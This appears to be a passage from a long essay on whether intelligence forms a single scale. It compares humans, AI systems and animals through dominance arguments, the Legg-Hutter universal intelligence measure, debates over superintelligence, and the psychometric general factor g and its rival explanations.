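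Schneider argues that AI might never pass through a humanlike stage. Developers who fix a system's deficits have no reason to weaken its strengths, so it could go directly from savant to superintelligence. To illustrate this with the invented scores, let B stand for a human, and suppose that an AI system starts with C's scores, then has A's, and finally reaches (5, 4, 4, 4). At first the human dominates it, then the two are incomparable, and at the end it dominates the human. It never has the same abilities as the human. On a line this would be impossible, since anything that moves gradually from below a point to above it must pass through that point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise but reject a comparison with climbing a mountain, where hikers can take different paths but all must pass the three-quarter mark, because they think that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter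 mark.

They prefer to speak of *strange intelligence*, partly because the word "savant" has fed stereotypes about autistic people. A system with strange intelligence has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and they warn against reading too much into its mistakes. Some image classifiers can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which shows that they do not dominate us. The mistake would also prove that these classifiers ranked below us if all agents stood on one ladder, with each able to do everything that those below it could do. Likewise, optical illusions show that humans do not dominate systems that are immune to them.

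### Weights from purposes and from correlations

One reply is that people usually compare agents for some purpose, and that purpose determines the weights. A warehouse manager who needs someone to keep track of stock may have good reason to count memory twice, and for that manager A is better than B. Exact weights aren't always necessary. Suppose memory matters at least as much as arithmetic for a job, and planning at least as much as vision. A leads B by 2 on memory and by 1 on planning, and trails by 2 on arithmetic and by 1 on vision. So A can't score lower than B overall, whatever the exact weights are.

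This seems right, but it does little to defend a single scale of intelligence, because it gives us many rankings, each of fitness for some job. An accountant looking for an assistant could reasonably rank B above A, and neither employer would be making a mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they already say that intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

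A stronger reply is to challenge the fourth premise directly. If abilities correlate strongly, the weights hardly matter. Take ten abilities again, and suppose that one researcher counts only the first five and another counts only the last five, which is about as much as they could disagree about weights. If the abilities are unrelated, the researchers will agree on the order of half the pairs of agents, as they would by chance. But if every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the two totals correlate at 0.83, and the researchers agree on about 81% of pairs of agents. They agree more often when the weights are less extreme. If one researcher counts the first five abilities three times as much as the last five and the other does the reverse, they agree on about 90% of pairs.

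So most pairs in this population are incomparable, but most also keep the same order when the weights change a lot. The ranking claim is nearly true for such agents. A defender of a single scale can reasonably say that "more intelligent" is no more problematic than "healthier" or "richer", which also have borderline cases.

However, this reply works only where abilities are correlated, and correlations among people don't show that abilities are correlated across people, crows and language models. Showing this requires separate evidence, which philosophical argument can't provide.

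### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

The boldest answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel came almost twenty years before their paper. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure for all possible agents that avoids choosing a list of tasks by including every task a computer could describe. Its weights come from a mathematical measure of simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

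Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

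Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. We count 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter want an agent to do well on average if it expects simple patterns, and the weights ensure this.

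The measure produces some definite rankings. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic program that records which actions have been rewarded scores higher, since it can exploit regularities in a huge number of simple environments. Legg and Hutter are not sure that humans would score well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment, but Legg and Hutter regard this as a problem for testing rather than for the definition.

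*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. One difficulty is that the razor is advice about what to believe, whereas the weights set how much success in each environment counts. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". Its description is far shorter than that of chess, so it gets far more weight. A person could follow Occam's razor and still think that playing chess well shows more intelligence than alternating between "up" and "down".

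The weights also depend on the choice of *reference machine*, which the formula does not show. This machine runs the programs, and its language determines how long they are. Switching machines changes all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, so theorists often ignore the difference. But a change of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

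In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. Any program that an agent could follow, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine for which Hutter defined it, can score close to zero on another. One such machine has a very short program for an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Because the program is so short, this environment gets nearly all the weight in the score.

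Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, and their result doesn't show that two sensible machines would disagree much about, say, people and mice. But excluding contrived machines requires a test of which machines are natural, and nobody had found one when Leike and Hutter wrote. One attempt ranked machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the calculation had no solution. Another proposal allows only machines that a short program can translate into some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter replaced an arbitrary choice of weights with an arbitrary choice of machine. This is some progress, because "use a simple machine" is less open to manipulation than "use sensible weights", but it doesn't provide the privileged weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say don't exist.

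Another theorem in the same paper implies that no agent dominates any other if the list of tasks includes every computable environment. Even a chess champion doesn't dominate a program that always makes the same move. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. One computable environment leads up to that situation, then rewards one agent forever and gives the other nothing. A second environment does the opposite. One agent can therefore be better than another at everything only if the list leaves out some computable environments.

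### Whether superintelligence needs a scale

Much of the interest in a single scale comes from the idea that AI could become far more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, except that "virtually all" permits a few exceptions. The phrase "of interest" limits the list of tasks, which the theorem shows is necessary. "Greatly" requires a way to measure how far apart two agents are within each domain, but not a way to weigh one domain against another. A system could therefore meet this definition even if intelligence had many dimensions.

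The definition only compares a system with humans, and one can't use it to rank all agents. Consider three agents with scores of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Each is better than the next on two of the three abilities, and the last is better than the first on two. Even if an agent must be better on nine abilities out of ten to rank above another, ten agents can still form a circle in which each ranks above the next.

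Some of Bostrom's claims need a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which a machine first reaches "approximate parity" with a human baseline and later with the combined intellect of humanity. A system that is incomparable with humans is at parity with them only for particular weights on the different abilities, as A is with B. When AI reaches human level would therefore depend on the weights, but when it surpasses people at everything on a given list would not.

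The idea of an intelligence explosion depends less on a single scale of intelligence than it may seem to. I. J. Good, the mathematician who described it in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. But the next step of his argument uses only one of these activities, designing machines. A system that designed better AI than people can, but was bad at poetry and at recognizing faces, could still start the process. Whether its successors then improved at poetry would depend on what they were designed to do.

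In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's own diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said it looked wrong, because Einstein should be way off to the right.

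If the line shows only an order, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter have nothing to disagree about, because moving Einstein to the right leaves the order unchanged. They disagree about distances, which require a unit. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein belongs close to the village idiot because their brains have the same parts and differ by minor adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. But similar designs don't establish similar intelligence, since a small change in design can make a large difference to performance, and two very different designs can perform equally well. Yudkowsky's wider point can be made without the line, because the best human physicist may still be far from the best possible physicist, and the same may be true of every other ability.

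Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer, criticized diagrams like this one in an essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He compared the ladder of intelligence to the ladder of evolution and said that neither exists. He argued that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, and that no evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which people can't do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

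This conclusion does not follow, because one agent can be better than another at every skill involved. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at the position than its writer, because they are far better at each of these skills. A reader of the blog raised the fair doubt that we know which skills make a good center fielder but may not know which skills make up intelligence.

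*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published a few weeks before Kelly's essay, parodies arguments of this kind. It claims to prove, with seven arguments, that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and there may be no clear order between a tall thin person and a short wide one, but a freight train is larger than both.

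Kelly had a better argument, that no single system will ever be superior to us in every dimension. Engineers face tradeoffs, and a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialized device does. He pointed out that after two hundred years of industry, there are machines that beat human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

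Tradeoffs of this kind hold for a fixed budget, and an AI system can have a much larger budget than a human brain. Even if a generalist is always worse than a specialist of the same size, it may be better than a smaller specialist. Specialists can also work together. If A and B team up and give each task to whichever is better at it, the team's scores are (5, 3, 4, 3), and it dominates both of its members. A real team would have to know which member to use and would need more resources to run. But if a collection of programs counts as one system, that system can surpass people at everything on the list even if each program is narrow.

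The dispute has since moved to internet forums, where people often post graphs of AI rising past the mouse, the chimpanzee and the human. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues that humans and AI don't fit on one scale, because no human could grow up to have an AI's combination of abilities. Its example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when the author asked for a text of exactly 269.

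Some replies questioned the example. One commenter gave the task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another said the task was unfair because language models process text in chunks that don't match words, so counting words is for them like a person speaking until they have said 269 words beginning with T. Other replies extended the author's point to animals. A chimpanzee probably beats an athletic human at planning a route through the treetops, and it is unclear where that puts the chimpanzee on the graph.

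One commenter conceded that AI abilities are uneven but defended the graph, because he or she expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would be a reasonable picture of the whole change, even though it would describe the systems in the middle badly. The original author answered that the line would be a poor description even if AI did broadly surpass human abilities.

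In terms of dominance, the graph is accurate at both ends. AI belongs below humans while they are better at everything on the list, and it will belong above them if it becomes better at everything on the list. In between, no height for AI is correct. How much this matters depends on how long the middle period lasts, which depends on what the list includes. If it includes arithmetic, the period began when calculating machines overtook people, decades before anyone drew these graphs, and it will last until people are no longer better at anything on the list.

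## The general factor in human test scores

Hundreds of studies have confirmed that people who do well on one kind of ability test tend to do well on others. Psychologists extract a general factor, *g*, from these scores. It is the best-supported example of one number that summarizes many abilities, but several quite different kinds of mind would produce the same number.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

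The evidence begins with Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). He tested how finely the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire could tell apart two musical notes, two shades of gray and two weights. For each sense, he looked for the smallest difference that a child could still judge correctly about eight times out of ten. He also tested pitch at a preparatory school for boys, where he had examination results in four subjects and a ranking of the boys' musical ability.

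Here are the correlations he found at the preparatory school. The last column contains loadings fitted to them, which are explained below.

| | Classics | French | English | Math | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
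| Math | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. It is surprising for pairs like classics and pitch, since knowing Latin doesn't obviously help someone hear which of two notes is higher.

The table also has a less visible pattern. Divide each number in the classics column by the number beside it in the math column. The result is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, though it is 1.47 for pitch. A nearly constant ratio is what we would expect if a single factor produced all the correlations. Suppose that a person's result on test $j$ is the sum of a general part and a part peculiar to that test:

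$$z_j = l_j\, g + e_j$$

The *loading* $l_j$ is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{jk} = l_j\, l_k$$

The ratio between the classics and math columns is then the ratio of those two loadings, whatever the third test is. Extracting the factor means finding the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. The loadings in the table fit quite well. For classics and music they give 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. They miss by more than 0.04 in only two of the fifteen cases, both involving pitch. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the six squares average 64%. A person's score on *g* is a weighted sum of test results that gives more weight to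 tests with high loadings.

Spearman drew bolder conclusions than his data could support. He reasoned that measurement errors weaken correlations and worked out a correction for them. For the village children, the corrected correlation between intelligence and the ability to tell sensations apart was 1.01, and he concluded that the two had exactly the same common element. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the figure mostly reflects how rough an estimate from 24 children is. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" but declined to discuss its nature.

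### How much of the variation *g* holds

The general factor Spearman found in schoolboys' scores was unusually strong. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 or 50% of the variance when a large sample takes a varied set of tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the figure at about 40%.

The formula given earlier for the first principal component's share, $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$ for $n$ tests that all correlate at $r$, shows how strongly tests must correlate to produce such a figure. It comes from the plain sum of the tests. The variance of that sum is $n + n(n-1)r$, because it contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing this by $n$ brings the weights back within their limit, and dividing again by the total variance, which is also $n$, gives the share. Ten tests that correlate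 at 0.3 give 37%. As the number of tests grows, the share falls toward $r$. Modest correlations are therefore enough to produce a general factor of the size usually found in humans.

The same percentage can mean different things for different sets of tests. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports that *g* accounted for 38.9% of the variance in test scores among 76,783 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. This *g* came from only four tests, so by the formula an average correlation of about 0.19 is enough to produce that percentage.

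Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which *g* factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, so the choice of tests made little difference. The objection that any weighting of abilities is arbitrary is therefore much weaker when comparing people than when comparing species. It still has some force, because psychologists wrote all these batteries and had similar ideas about what to include.

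Burkart and colleagues report that *g* also predicts school achievement, occupation, job performance, social mobility, health and even survival, and that it predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. Lubinski (2025) notes that valid predictors of learning and work performance also reveal differences between demographic groups, even when the predictions are unbiased, so using them always raises questions of fairness.

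### Thurstone, Gardner and the hierarchy

Spearman's data posed a problem for a one-factor theory. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the corrected correlation between Latin and French was 0.86, so each language had something of its own that *g* didn't cover. Clusters of related tests like these turned out to be common. Vocabulary scores, for example, correlate more strongly with reading comprehension scores than with mental rotation scores.

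In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone based a rival theory on these clusters. He replaced *g* with several *primary mental abilities*, such as verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and spatial visualization, which he proposed were unrelated to one another.

Thurstone was right about the clusters but wrong to think they were unrelated. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.32. A verbal ability and a spatial ability can explain the strong correlations if each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability. But if these abilities were unrelated, the correlations between verbal and spatial tests would be zero. To get 0.32, they must correlate at 0.32 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.5. Real scores follow this pattern, and Thurstone revised his model accordingly. Other psychologists then put *g* one level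 above the abilities, where it accounts for the correlations between abilities rather than those between tests.

This answer to Thurstone is incomplete. The hierarchy refutes the idea that human abilities are independent, but it doesn't show that anything in the mind corresponds to its top level, *g*. As Kovacs and Conway point out, one can leave out that level and just report that the abilities are correlated. The model with *g* is a special case of this simpler description, so the model without *g* can fit any set of scores at least as well.

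The psychologist John Carroll provided the main evidence for the hierarchy in 1993, when he reanalyzed more than 460 sets of data. Psychologists later combined his scheme with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence to form the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes its three levels: dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and working memory in the middle, and *g* at the top. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on *g*, and processing speed has a lower one. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. A modern IQ report therefore typically contains an ability profile and an aggregate score.

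In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. He relied less on correlations than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and prodigies who are far ahead in only one field. He thought that ordinary tests mostly measure linguistic and logical skill. If so, it is not surprising that their scores correlate.

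Gardner's evidence that unusual people can be strong in one ability and weak in another doesn't show that abilities are unrelated in everyone else. At the preparatory school Spearman studied, musical ability correlated at 0.63 with classics and 0.51 with math. Spearman mentioned that the school's best musician was far from the top of the class academically, but he saw no conflict, because a correlation is a tendency with exceptions. It is harder to tell whether the bodily and personal intelligences correlate with other abilities, because there is less agreement about how to test them.

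### Why tests might correlate

Thermometer readings can be combined into one number, and so can prices. Thermometers agree because the temperature affects all of them, but a rise in a price index doesn't cause the price of bread to rise. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use examples of this kind to ask which sort of number *g* is. If it is like temperature, it affects people's scores on all the tests. If it is like a price index, psychologists still have to explain why the scores rise and fall together.

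The oldest explanation is that people differ in one capacity that affects everything they do. Spearman later thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck the efficiency of transmission in the nerves. Such a capacity could be a property of the whole brain that makes every ability work better, rather than an ability that a person uses, such as memory. But nobody has found a property that varies closely enough with *g*. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibers that connect its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

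Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that the data did not require a single capacity. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, which he called bonds. People differ in how well each one works, and being good at one has no connection with being good at another. Each test draws on a random 400 of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 400 work. Any two tests will then share about 160 processes, because 40% of the 400 in one test will also be in the other. The correlation between the tests is the shared part divided by the whole, 160/400, or 0.4. In general, with $N$ processes of which each test draws a share $p$,

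$$r = \frac{p^2 N}{pN} = p$$

The first component would account for 46% of the variance in ten such tests and about 40% in a very long battery. Human test scores usually give a similar figure, but here no single capacity produces it.

If two tests draw different shares of the bonds, $p_1$ and $p_2$, they correlate at $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. This is again a product of one number for each test, so Thomson's model produces the same constant ratios that Spearman had taken as a sign of *g*. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that this is no coincidence, because a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that Thomson therefore only divided *g* into parts and assumed what he had to explain. Thomson had heard this objection and insisted that he meant more than that *g* was composite.

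Tredoux is right that Thomson's model doesn't explain why so many processes should be useful for so many tests. But the model still has different causal implications from Spearman's theory. In Thomson's model, a drug that improved a single process would slightly improve scores on about 40% of tests and have no effect on the rest, whereas improving the general capacity Spearman proposed would improve scores on all tests.

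*Mutualism*, which van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by the way abilities grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for instance, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. van der Maas and colleagues borrow an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

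Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its rate of growth, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ measures how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The first term describes growth that slows down near the limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. The limits can be completely unrelated, which means that no child starts out with general talent. Even so, the abilities of adults will correlate. With ten abilities whose limits vary equally, and with every $M_{ij}$ equal to 0.07, the final correlations are about 0.42. Very weak help is enough, because each ability receives it from nine others.

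Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory* is closer to Thomson's, but it distinguishes two kinds of processes. Many kinds of tests require *executive processes*, which hold information in mind and keep attention on the task. Other processes serve only one kind of test, such as verbal or spatial tests. The theory treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Suppose a person has enough attention for half of the questions on a verbal test and enough verbal skill for 90% of them. If the two are independent, the person will answer 45% of the questions correctly. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 50%, and the same limit applies to spatial questions. People with weak executive processes therefore tend to do badly on all kinds of tests, although no single ability produces their answers.

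### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers can't tell which of these theories is right by comparing how well they fit the usual test scores. Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, according to *Measuring mental capacity*, even though they imply very different things about the brain. According to van der Maas and colleagues, if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Kovacs and Conway used process overlap theory to simulate scores without a unitary ability, and a model with *g* at the top still fitted them.

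Researchers disagree about what the effects of brain damage imply about general intelligence. An injury can harm a person's spatial abilities and spare the verbal ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway think this is strong evidence against a general ability that people use on every test, because damage to such an ability would impair both vocabulary and mental rotation. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If tests share processes (process sampling), or if abilities support one another (mutualism), damage in one place should cause losses in many abilities. But damage to a small area of the cortex causes local losses, which Protzko and Colom find consistent with models that include *g*, and perhaps with one version of Thomson's model, but not with process sampling or mutualism.

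I don't think either argument is decisive. If *g* were something like the speed of the nerves, it would have no particular location, and a small injury could destroy a special ability while leaving *g* almost unchanged. Mutualism is also compatible with the evidence. In the example with ten abilities, damage that permanently lowered one ability by 10 points would eventually lower each of the others by only about 1.6 points, and a loss that small would be easy to miss in an injured patient.

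Studies that follow people as they grow come closer to testing the mechanism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism explained these changes better than a *g* model or Cattell's *investment theory*, in which people use fluid intelligence to acquire crystallized intelligence. This is good evidence for mutualism, but the study covered only two abilities, and something unmeasured, such as better schooling, might have improved both.

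In *Beyond Structure and Change* (October 2026), Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues reported four studies of Greek-speaking children that complicate both the single-capacity explanation of *g* and mutualism. *g* was strong each time they tested the children, but it was only very weakly related to how each child changed. In the study that tested children three times, a year apart, those who improved broadly in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. If one capacity drove all growth, we would expect a child's abilities to rise together. Mutualism also predicts links between abilities within a growing child, but in a study with repeated training sessions these links were much weaker than the correlations between children. The size of this difference is uncertain because measures of change contain more error than measures of level.

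Historical trends in test scores are evidence against a single capacity. Over the twentieth century, scores on tests of reasoning about abstract patterns rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. If *g* had risen, all of these scores should have risen substantially. Defenders of *g* can reply that the gains were in narrower abilities. That may be true, but their theory becomes hard to test if they attribute every conflicting result to abilities lower in the hierarchy.

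Genetic studies have found that different cognitive traits share some of their associated genes, which is compatible with a single capacity. But *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* compared a genetic *g*, drawn from seven such traits, with 20 other characteristics. Five of these, including educational attainment and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had links to cognition that *g* could not fully explain.

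The dispute remains open in late 2026. Tredoux defends Spearman, while Krakauer treats a single underlying capacity as only a theoretical possibility. The explanations may each be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine several of them in one model, in which abilities help one another, tests overlap in what they measure, and some processes, such as working memory, have more influence than others. This model seems more plausible than any one explanation alone, but it is harder to refute. There is good evidence that a general factor summarises people's test scores, but the claim that a single underlying capacity causes those scores is not well supported.

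### What *g* leaves out

*g* describes how people differ from one another, not how much they can do. If everyone's scores on every test doubled, the correlations between the tests would stay the same, and so would the loadings and the percentage of variance that *g* accounts for. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have cognitive abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be no one left to differ from.

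An ability that everyone has in full can't show up in correlations, so it contributes nothing to *g*. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) explains that test designers reinforce this by dropping questions that everybody or nobody can answer, because these reveal no differences. The basic visual puzzles that adults solved far more often than AI models did would be nearly useless in an adult IQ test, but they would still belong in any comparison of people with AI models.

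*g* also doesn't measure how general any one mind is. If *g* accounts for 40% of the variance in a population, it doesn't follow that each person's mind is 40% general. Someone with a high *g* score may still have uneven abilities, because a weighted sum can hide the differences between them, as it did for Ben and Cal. Measuring the generality of one agent requires a method that doesn't depend on comparing it with others.

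The strength of *g* also depends on who is tested, so it has no single true value. Before Spearman published, researchers at Columbia University had given mental tests to students and found an average correlation between the tests of only 0.09. Spearman thought a university was a poor place to look for natural correlations, because students put their effort into the subjects that serve their own purposes. Selection could also lower the correlations, because if a university admits only people with high *g*, its students will differ less in *g* than the public does. To find a *g* among mice, researchers would have to test many mice, and the result would describe how those mice differ from one another, not how a mouse compares with a person.

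## General factors within animal species

Researchers look for *g* in animals much as psychologists do in people. They give the members of one species several tasks, such as learning a maze or getting food from behind a barrier, and score each animal on each task. Then they compute the correlations between the tasks and extract the first factor. A common standard, stated in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023), is that a species has *g* if every task loads positively on this factor and the factor explains more than 30% of the variance. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, puts the reported figures for animals at 30 to 60%. The usual figure for people is about 40%, but the percentage is a poor guide to whether animals have a *g* as strong as ours, and some of the studies behind it are much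 better than others.

### Mice

Some of the best evidence for a general factor within an animal species comes from mice. The neuroscientist Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave mice five tasks designed to require different kinds of learning. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that in several of these experiments, all the tasks correlated positively and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance. If every pair of tasks correlated equally, those percentages would imply correlations of about 0.23 to 0.29, a little lower than is typical for people. Mice that did well on the five tasks also had better working memory, as people with high *g* do.

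The main doubt is whether the tasks were different enough. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) complain in *A Modular Mind* that the tasks given to mice are "basically all spatial". If so, the factor may reflect only differences in how well mice find their way around. Most of the mice were also males raised in standard laboratory cages, so it is unclear how far the result extends to mice in general.

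### Monkeys, apes and dogs

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a more varied battery of 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the experimenter put food behind barrier A five times in a row and then, while the monkey watched, behind barrier B. A monkey failed if it still reached behind A. In another, it had to grab a raisin swinging on a cable tie. The tasks' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 for the raisin task to 0.54 for the barrier task. Squaring the loadings shows that the general factor accounted for about 13% of the variance in an average task, compared with 64% for Spearman's schoolboys.

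Banerjee and colleagues emphasize that every loading was clearly above zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their model defines a loading as the square root of a share of variance, which can't be negative. In a more informative test, they used each monkey's general score to predict which of two monkeys had done better on a task. The predictions were right 64.5% of the time, and random scores did better in only about 2% of simulations. So the tamarins probably differed in something general, but it had a small effect on any one task.

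Amici and colleagues found even less evidence of *g*. They analyzed the results of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks, which tested self-control, memory, keeping track of hidden food as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. Consistent differences between members of the same species explained less than 4% of the variation, even counting differences confined to one kind of task, which leaves almost nothing for *g* to explain. However, 66% of the variation was error, and in nine of the tasks each animal had at most three trials, which makes differences between individuals hard to measure.

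Bohn, Völter and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026). They gave six tasks to 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable characteristics of the individual ape predicted its performance better than passing circumstances did. In an earlier study, *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), the group found that four of five tasks measured apes reliably.

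With additional data on the same apes, Bohn and colleagues found substantial positive correlations among the nonsocial tasks, such as reasoning about quantities. The social tasks, such as following a person's attention, did not correlate with the nonsocial ones or even with one another. This is a problem both for a general factor covering everything apes do and for an ability profile. An ape's average over these social tasks would not measure a unified social ability. Bohn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that the clusters one would expect from human results are missing.

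The structure of mental abilities in dogs looks more like that in people. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 pet dogs. They dropped measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, and the remaining five fell into two groups. Persistence, solving a puzzle box and remembering where food was formed one group, and two kinds of learning from rewards formed the other. The abilities represented by the two groups correlated at 0.47. When 72 of the dogs took the tests again, a model with a general factor above these two abilities fitted best.

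But Bognár and colleagues compared this model only with one in which the two abilities were unrelated and one with no separate abilities. With only two abilities, a model with *g* above them fits exactly as well as one in which they are merely correlated. So their result is good evidence that the abilities are correlated in dogs, but not that a further capacity underlies them.

### Birds and a fish

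The results for birds are mixed. In song sparrows, researchers needed two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that this may be because a sparrow's scores vary a lot from one year to the next.

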